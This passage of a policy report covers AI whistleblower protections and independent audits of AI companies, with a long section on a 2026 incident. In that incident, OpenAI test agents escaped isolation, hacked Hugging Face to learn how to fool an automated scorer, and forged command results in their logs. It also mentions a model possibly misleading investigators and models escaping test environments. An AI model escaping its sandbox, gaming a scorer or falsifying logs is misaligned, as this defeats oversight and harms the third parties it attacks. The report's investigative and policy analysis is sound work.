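Senator Charles Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792, U.S. Congress, 2025) with support from both parties on 15 May 2025. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and it was still pending on 5 November. It will lapse unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

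The bill would protect people in every job at an AI company, and the danger they report wouldn't have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. It would cover reports of weaknesses that might let a foreign power steal a model, which was the subject of Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo. Companies couldn't use a contract to make employees give up these rights or take their claims to private arbitration. Employees would have six years after the retaliation to make a claim, or three years after learning the relevant facts if that is later, but no more than ten years after the retaliation.

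Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill on behalf of the AI Whistleblower Initiative but want Congress to amend it. They object mainly to the clause on dangers, which protects a report that the company failed "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. An employee would therefore need to show both the danger and the poor response. They say no comparable law has this requirement, and that a company could point to any response, however superficial, as a defence. The requirement does filter out reports about faults the company has already fixed, an advantage they don't mention, but an agency can read a report and see that the fault is gone. Whether an employee keeps her job shouldn't depend on how well the company handled the problem she reported.

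They also want to cover outside testers. A researcher at an evaluation group may discover that a company reported only its favourable results. But she is employed by the evaluation group, which sometimes works with the company under an unpaid partnership, so the bill wouldn't clearly protect her. SB 53 doesn't clearly protect her either, so the assessors who recently gained access to OpenAI's internal systems may have less protection than the staff they talk to. A 2002 law protecting people who report fraud at listed companies had a similar gap. By 2010 the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress then extended the law to subsidiaries, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that it also covered contractors' employees.

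Gitau and colleagues suggest fines of up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue for retaliation. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the maximum would be $5 million, 500 times California's maximum of $10,000. They also propose protecting unvested equity, which is often a large part of an AI researcher's pay, and forbidding companies to retaliate through an employee's visa.

### State duties and federal pre-emption

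S. 1792 would protect reports about violations of federal law but not state law, and the main American rules on frontier AI are state laws. Reports about violations of those rules could gain protection if Congress made them federal law. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* describes a House draft that combined whistleblower protections with a three-year ban on state laws about model development. Its drafters later split it up. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that one part, the FRONTIER Act, would turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, who helped write the act, is now revising it to override only state laws that are less strict.

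A federal override of state AI rules would affect whistleblowers even if Congress left their protections alone. If it cancelled California's duty to follow a published framework and didn't replace it, an employee who reported that a company had broken its framework would no longer be reporting a violation of law. An equivalent federal duty would solve this, because section 1102.5 also covers violations of federal law. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises Anthropic's draft federal bill, which would also protect whistleblowers while overriding some state rules on risk disclosure and incident reporting. Its value to employees would depend on whether it let them report everything they can report now.

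Other proposals may reach the next Congress. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) announces a bill to protect whistleblowers at any company under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator, won a House seat in November and has proposed federal protection for AI whistleblowers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

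### New York and Illinois

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has no employee protections, but New York staff aren't worse off than Californians. New York's general whistleblower law already covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, with no requirement of 50 deaths, and it protects contractors and former employees. A worker must normally make a good-faith effort to tell her supervisor before going to a public body. She can skip that step in some cases, such as when the danger is imminent and serious or when she reasonably expects the employer to destroy evidence.

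Illinois's general law gives employees similar protection, apart from anything the state's frontier AI law, SB 315, adds. The two states therefore protect many AI workers from retaliation more broadly than California does, even though California has a law specifically for them and most of the companies are based there.

### One skipped test under each law

Suppose an engineer learns that nobody tested whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The company's framework didn't require the test for this model, and she knows of no law that did.

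Section 1102.5 protects her only if she reasonably believes that someone broke a law, but the belief can be reasonable even if it is wrong. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, where careful readers disagree about what a framework requires, an employee might be protected even if a court later accepted the company's reading. She should also check what the company told the public. If it claimed to have assessed biological risks, the missing test might make that claim false, which would itself be a violation.

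SB 53's protection for reporting dangers depends first on her job. A member of the testing team is probably a covered employee, while a web developer who noticed the missing test probably isn't. The missing test shows only that the company doesn't know whether the model is dangerous. If she thinks 2 percent of similar models would give serious help with a weapon, she can't tell whether a court would call the risk "material", because the legislature set no minimum probability. Her case would be much stronger if the previous model had scored just below the company's limit and the new one was more capable.

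In New York or Illinois she wouldn't need to predict more than 50 casualties or have a particular job, but she would still need evidence of a specific danger. S. 1792 would help her in much the same way, except that the company could answer that it had considered the risk and judged the test unnecessary. The court would then decide whether that response was appropriate.

If she worked in Dublin, she might be wrong to think no rule applied. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, so leaving out a major test could be a breach even if no document named that test. She could send the AI Office the same report from San Francisco, but California's section 1102.5 covers only reports about violations of federal, state or local law, and an Irish court would have little power over her Californian manager. So her protection would depend more on her office and job title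 than on her evidence.

### How serious a danger the law should require

A low threshold for legal protection can be misused. If any worry about safety counts, an employee who lost an argument over a release can report the dispute to the attorney general and then claim that every later setback at work is retaliation. Bullock and Arnold also warn that an overly broad law could let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors. But people who report serious dangers early rarely have proof, and a high threshold makes them choose between waiting for it and risking their jobs.

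An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose 100 employees have concerns, 10 about real dangers and 90 based on mistakes or disagreements. Under a low threshold, 9 of the 10 and 45 of the 90 make a report. Under a high threshold, 3 from each group do. The low threshold therefore brings in 6 more reports of real dangers and 42 more that lead nowhere, a ratio of 1 to 7. The low threshold is better if finding one more real danger is worth more than the time spent reading 7 reports that lead nowhere. That is surely true of dangers that come anywhere near SB 53's definition of a catastrophe, provided that the reports stay confidential and somebody competent reads them.

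A draft of the California report on frontier AI policy seemed to suggest a different limit, protecting people who report lawful dangers only if the company had also broken its own policy. Courts could apply this limit easily by comparing the company's conduct with its policy. Bullock and Arnold objected that it would discourage companies from adopting strong policies, just as fines for broken frameworks can, because staff at a company that promised nothing would have no protection for reporting lawful dangers. SB 53 has a milder form of this problem, since breaking a published framework is one of the main things it lets ordinary employees report. Its separate protection for reporting dangers makes up for this, but only for covered employees.

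The worry about trade secrets is weaker when reports go only to the government. Since 2016, a federal law has given people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official solely to report a suspected violation of law. But the immunity doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law. An engineer who documents such a danger may need to leave out the model's design or ask a lawyer what she can safely hand over.

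The better solution is for the law to protect anyone who confidentially reports a reasonable worry to an expert office, but to require stronger grounds before protecting someone who goes public. This only works if such an office exists. The Institute for Law & AI says that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to act when nobody has broken a law, that the state's Office of Emergency Services lacks clear power to make companies change course, and that no federal body has established jurisdiction over these risks. Under present law, an engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law could keep her job, but her report could lead to no action.

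### Paying whistleblowers

S. 1792 doesn't offer whistleblowers rewards. Supporters of rewards point to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which by mid-2025 had paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers, an average of about $5 million each. Protection against retaliation can at best restore an employee to the position she had before she reported. It doesn't compensate her for years of litigation or for the jobs her colleagues won't give her afterwards, and an employee with a lot of equity can lose much more than her salary.

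Opponents fear that rewards would attract weak tips and tempt people to wait while a problem grows, because a larger fine means a larger reward. Companies could also attack a whistleblower's motives more easily. The fear about weak tips has some basis, since few of the commission's thousands of tips earn anything, but poor tips are quick to discard. Waiting is a worse problem at an AI company, where a danger might become irreversible. A law could discourage waiting by paying less to people who delayed without good reason.

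A reward scheme modelled on the commission's would also fit AI badly. The commission pays 10 to 30 percent of what it collects, and only when the penalties exceed $1 million. A danger that breaks no law produces no penalty, so there would be nothing to share. Even when a company breaches SB 53, the fine is at most $1 million per violation. Thirty percent of that is $300,000, compared with the roughly $2 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to lose. Legislators who wanted to pay for early warnings would need a separate fund and someone to judge what each warning was worth.

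Some AI staff may qualify for existing whistleblower rewards. An employee who knows that a company misled investors about its safety can report it to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and one who knows that it cheated a government customer can sue on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act.

### Telling the press

Neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 protects someone who goes to a journalist. The EU directive protects them if they first reported to an authority that took no appropriate action in time, if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger, or if going to the authorities would probably be useless or expose them to retaliation. Gitau and colleagues want similar exceptions in S. 1792.

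The US already lets many federal employees speak to the press. In 2003 the Transportation Security Administration warned its air marshals of a possible hijacking plot, then cancelled their overnight missions to save money on hotels. Robert MacLean, one of the marshals, complained to his supervisor and to an inspector general's office without success, then told a reporter. Members of Congress protested, and the agency reversed the decision within days. It fired MacLean in 2006, after discovering that he was the source. Nearly nine years later, in 2015, the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 in his favor because an agency regulation, not a statute, had forbidden the disclosure.

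Confidential reporting can also be too slow for AI. Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, an authority has three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases, and a company might release several models in that time. But a right to go public whenever an authority is slow would cover almost every dispute, including those in which the authority was still checking a weak claim. The exception that allows public disclosure when danger is imminent is narrower and easier to defend.

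The harm publicity can do depends on what the employee has to reveal. Shane Jones's letters about Microsoft's image generator contained no secrets, since anyone could repeat his tests. But a tester who finds that an unreleased model can design a dangerous virus might spread the method by publishing her proof. If she told a reporter about the danger and left out the details, outsiders would have only her word for it. An authority that could inspect the model in confidence and stop its release would help her far more than legal protection for talking to a reporter.

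## Independent investigations and audits

An outsider who can't see a company's logs may be able to rely on an investigator who can. How far to rely on that investigator depends on the answers to five questions:

1. Who chooses the investigator and sets the questions? A company can hire a tough investigator and still give it a narrow task.
2. Who pays, and does the investigator hope for more work from the same company?
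3. What can the investigator see, and who selects it?
4. Whom may the investigator interview, and can those people speak without fear of their managers?
5. Who controls publication, including cuts?

An investigator can do well on some of these and badly on others. A company's own compliance team fails the first even if its staff are honest. WilmerHale had wide access to documents when it reviewed the OpenAI board dispute, but OpenAI published only a summary.

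### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart and offline, but they found a way to exchange messages and reach the internet. Two reports on the attack came out on 26 August. OpenAI wrote one, with help from the security company CrowdStrike. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, wrote the other with Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems.

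METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) includes enough detail to answer all five questions. OpenAI invited the two groups, chose the dates they would examine and agreed seven questions with them. Six closely followed a list METR had already published, and OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were any good.

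METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. METR also acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that it didn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It says this influenced some of its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but that it stands by its conclusions.

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They read records of about 1,300 agents, including the agents' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. They could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI had restricted access to. They also spoke in some depth with nine researchers. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR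 could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important, and it marked where this had happened, such as in a passage on how the main model was trained and used.

### Checking whether the records were complete

A company that selects which records to hand over can mislead an investigator without altering any of them. OpenAI first gave METR about 80 selected transcripts and then about 200 more. On the second visit, METR drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board, 15 of which concerned the attack, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15. It could match only three of the messages to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and could match roughly 30 percent, so the investigators had been missing most of the relevant activity.

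OpenAI then invited them back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, which it had picked with a simple search that it explained to them. This time METR traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in its set. If the set had covered only 95 percent of the messages, the chance of tracing at least 99 would have been

$$0.95^{100}+100\times 0.05\times 0.95^{99}\approx 0.04,$$

so METR had good grounds for estimating that its coverage was well above 95 percent. Other investigators could use the same test wherever a company keeps two records of the same events. It can't detect an event that is missing from both.

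The extra access changed the findings, because METR learned only on its third visit that some agents had successfully forged the results of their own commands in the transcripts. If OpenAI had declined to extend the original two-day visit, the public might never have heard about this from an outside source.

Three people couldn't read all the material, so METR relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Sol made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and METR couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

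### Where the two accounts differ

The two accounts differ most clearly on the agents' motive. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) wrote that its models had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions to the test. According to METR, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours, days before the attack. But they expected an automated scorer to check how they had got the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check. METR's version is more worrying, because an agent that studies how to fool a scorer could also make other safety tests useless.

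In its technical report, OpenAI still describes the agents as looking for solutions online. But in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day, it accepts that most agents already had the answer and kept going because of the scorer. The technical report therefore differs from OpenAI's own summary almost as much as it differs from METR's report.

OpenAI's and METR's accounts of tampering are harder to reconcile. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found forged command results in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined, all of them small experiments. Both can be right if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different record from the one METR read. Both can also be right if OpenAI meant only attempts to change earlier entries, because METR also found no evidence that those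 succeeded. OpenAI could settle this by explaining which record its monitors use.

Some of OpenAI's claims remain unchecked because they fell outside METR's scope, including the claim that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI left out the exact prompt its researchers gave the agents and did not respond when she asked about it. METR writes that the instructions clearly limited the agents to one intended method, so the agents were probably not just following orders.

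### What the findings mean for earlier complaints

OpenAI's report contains the best evidence on missed warnings. An internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the same kind of activity, and the on-call responders advised that the test didn't need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, the leaders who handled the response didn't realise how important the message board was, and testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. METR had no mandate to check this history, which rests on OpenAI's own admissions.

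The table compares the two reports with complaints that insiders made before or after them.

| Complaint | What the reports add |
|---|---|
| David Robinson: OpenAI lets failures happen and then fixes them | Considerable support, because staff saw warning signs for weeks and testing continued |
| David Robinson: a monitor failed to stop a model in training | Nothing, because this was a different event |
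| Axios's sources: models learn to cheat on tests that they are rewarded for passing | Strong support for the models involved |
| Axios's sources: some unreleased models hide their reasoning | Little support, because METR searched for agents planning to disguise their reasoning from the scorer and found none, though the sources may have meant other models |
| Jacob Coxon: AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything" | Some support for the trend, but not for "anything" |
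| Leopold Aschenbrenner: OpenAI's security in 2023 was too weak to stop foreign spies | Very little, because the year and the attacker were different |
| Former staff: OpenAI rushed the GPT-4o tests and starved a safety team of computing power | Nothing |

The reports also have no bearing on whether Sam Altman was candid with his board. The attack doesn't prove everything insiders have said about OpenAI, just as one false allegation doesn't prove that a company's critics are liars.

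The Decoder reports that METR called for a fuller inquiry, in which investigators would trace such behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the planned fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner. The August report was one of these narrower investigations.

### Standing arrangements

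*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation group Apollo Research, argues that outside tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. These tests also miss problems in the procedures around a model, such as company monitors that don't cover every use of it. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so the argument served its interests, but the facts support it. The model mainly responsible for the attack was never meant for release, so a test before release would not have covered it.

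Several arrangements now go further, though most are at an early stage.

| Arrangement | What outsiders do | Stage at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | METR assesses the company's argument that its models' risks are acceptable | Several completed |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | A METR team has access similar to an employee's | Under way since October |
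| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Four research groups examine agreed subjects | Agreements announced on 16 November |
| Compliance reviews of Anthropic's safety policy | Reviewers check whether the company followed its own procedures | Promised, with no commitment to publish the findings |
| Audits under Illinois law | Auditors examine large AI companies every year | Due to begin in 2028 |

The risk report reviews have the longest record. In a risk report, Anthropic explains what could go wrong with its models and why it thinks its safeguards are sufficient. METR published its first review in October 2025. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by the models covered was very low but not zero, but disagreed with parts of the argument. Outsiders learn more from such a review than from a simple pass, because it shows which steps of the argument a knowledgeable critic accepts.

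Dario Amodei promised embedded evaluators in September 2026, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that METR had begun to receive access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Separately, METR is investigating the incidents in which Anthropic's models got out of sealed test environments and into other organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

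OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the voluntary accord that AI companies had signed at the White House, under which they would work with outside auditors or evaluators. thezvi welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of access like an employee's. The criticism is fair, since most employees can read a company's internal messages and the four groups can't. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so it could still keep the promise later.

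Both companies' announcements describe the evaluators' access but not their findings. Outsiders should therefore give the companies some credit for letting evaluators in, but shouldn't yet treat that access as evidence that either company is safe.

The Illinois audits will be the only arrangement in the table that a company can't cancel, unless Congress overrides the state's law first. But they are more than a year away, and a company may train several generations of models before the first one.

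### Auditors who depend on the companies

Evaluators need the companies' permission to work, and some need their money. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked CNBC who would pay for the work and argued that it needs a viable business model, in an article that Formosa Deportiva republished as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Anthropic will pay one evaluator, Accenture, directly, and the two firms have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Anthropic itself lists independence among the things an evaluator needs. A group of evaluators wrote in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

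The managers who run Accenture's partnership with Anthropic may care a great deal about keeping it, even though Accenture is far too large for its total income to depend on one client. Small nonprofits depend on AI companies in a different way. METR doesn't need Anthropic's fees, but it would have much less to study if Anthropic shut down.

Dependence weakens praise more than criticism. Suppose one company in five has a serious fault. An independent auditor finds and reports the fault 80 percent of the time, while a dependent one reports it only 40 percent of the time, and neither invents faults. After a clean report from the independent auditor, the chance that the company has the fault falls from 20 percent to

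$$\frac{0.2\times 0.2}{0.2\times 0.2+0.8}\approx 5\%.$$

A clean report from the dependent auditor lowers the probability of a fault only to about 13 percent. But if either auditor reports a fault, an outsider has good reason to believe it. METR's findings on tampering are credible partly for this reason.

A good experiment suggests that changing who pays auditors can make their reports more accurate. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal levels as legal. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors were about 80 percent less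 likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered most. Checking whether a model is scheming is also harder than remeasuring a chimney's emissions with the right instrument, because two honest experts may disagree about the answer. Still, AI companies could pay into a common fund and let somebody else assign the evaluators, who would need a right of access that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

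The US National Transportation Safety Board, which Congress funds, decides for itself how to investigate a plane crash, can demand records and testimony, and publishes its own conclusions. Manufacturers help it establish the facts but take no part in its final analysis. The board also has procedures for protecting aircraft makers' secrets. AI companies could object that an investigator with these powers would see their own valuable secrets, and similar procedures could address that concern.

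### Staff who are afraid to talk

Even an auditor who can see every document may need someone to explain which ones matter. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues "are afraid to speak" and worried that someone would search their personal phones. OpenAI, which had accused the three of mishandling sensitive information, disputed this account and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors.

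Balesni had just lost his job, and he was passing on what others had told him. But the fear he described would be reasonable even if the dismissals were justified, because OpenAI hasn't said publicly what the three shared. Employees who don't know what they are allowed to share may avoid evaluators altogether. OpenAI's limits on what Apollo may publish from conversations with employees could make this worse.

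Records can reveal some of what staff are afraid to tell evaluators. METR could tell that its transcripts were incomplete by sampling messages, without relying on anyone at OpenAI to say so. But records don't include concerns that nobody dared to write down. A company that wants useful audits could give staff a written list of what they may tell evaluators and forbid managers from asking who spoke. Evaluators could also report how many interviews they requested and how many people declined, so that readers can judge how much to discount the other findings.

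### Audits against a company's own rules

Many audits only compare what a company did with what it promised. Under version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the outside compliance review covered whether the company followed procedure, not whether the results were good. A company with weak rules can pass such a review every year. An auditor watching OpenAI in early July might have found that staff followed the incident procedures then in force, and the attack would still have happened.

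Compliance reviews are still worth having, because outsiders often can't establish even the basic facts. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could have found out how many OpenAI employees were using the model and for what. That would have been strong evidence of whether its internal use was "large-scale".

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a more ambitious kind of audit, in which a company states its safety claims and evaluators try to verify or falsify them. For example, if a company claims that its monitor catches nearly all attempts by a model to escape, evaluators could stage a few hundred attempts and count how many it catches. This tests whether a safeguard works rather than whether the paperwork is in order. It is less useful against dangers that the company didn't think to make claims about, so evaluators also need to be free to add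 their own claims.

Neither kind of audit can settle how much risk is acceptable. In the case of Robinson's complaint about the monitor, an auditor with the design documents and the logs could establish whether the monitor was supposed to stop the model, whether it did, and how long staff took to react. Suppose the auditor then tests a repaired monitor and finds that it stops 99 percent of dangerous actions, and that models attempt about 500 a year, so about five a year would get through. Even if both sides agreed with every number in the audit, Robinson might think that five is far too many, while OpenAI's leaders might accept five if they were minor and the alternative was a long delay.

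The auditor could still narrow the argument by estimating how much each alternative would help and how long it would take. If a second monitor would cut the number from five to one and delay each model by a week, the two sides could argue about whether that reduction is worth the delay. Legislators or voters may have a better claim than either side to decide, since the people whose systems the agents attack have no say in the company's schedule.
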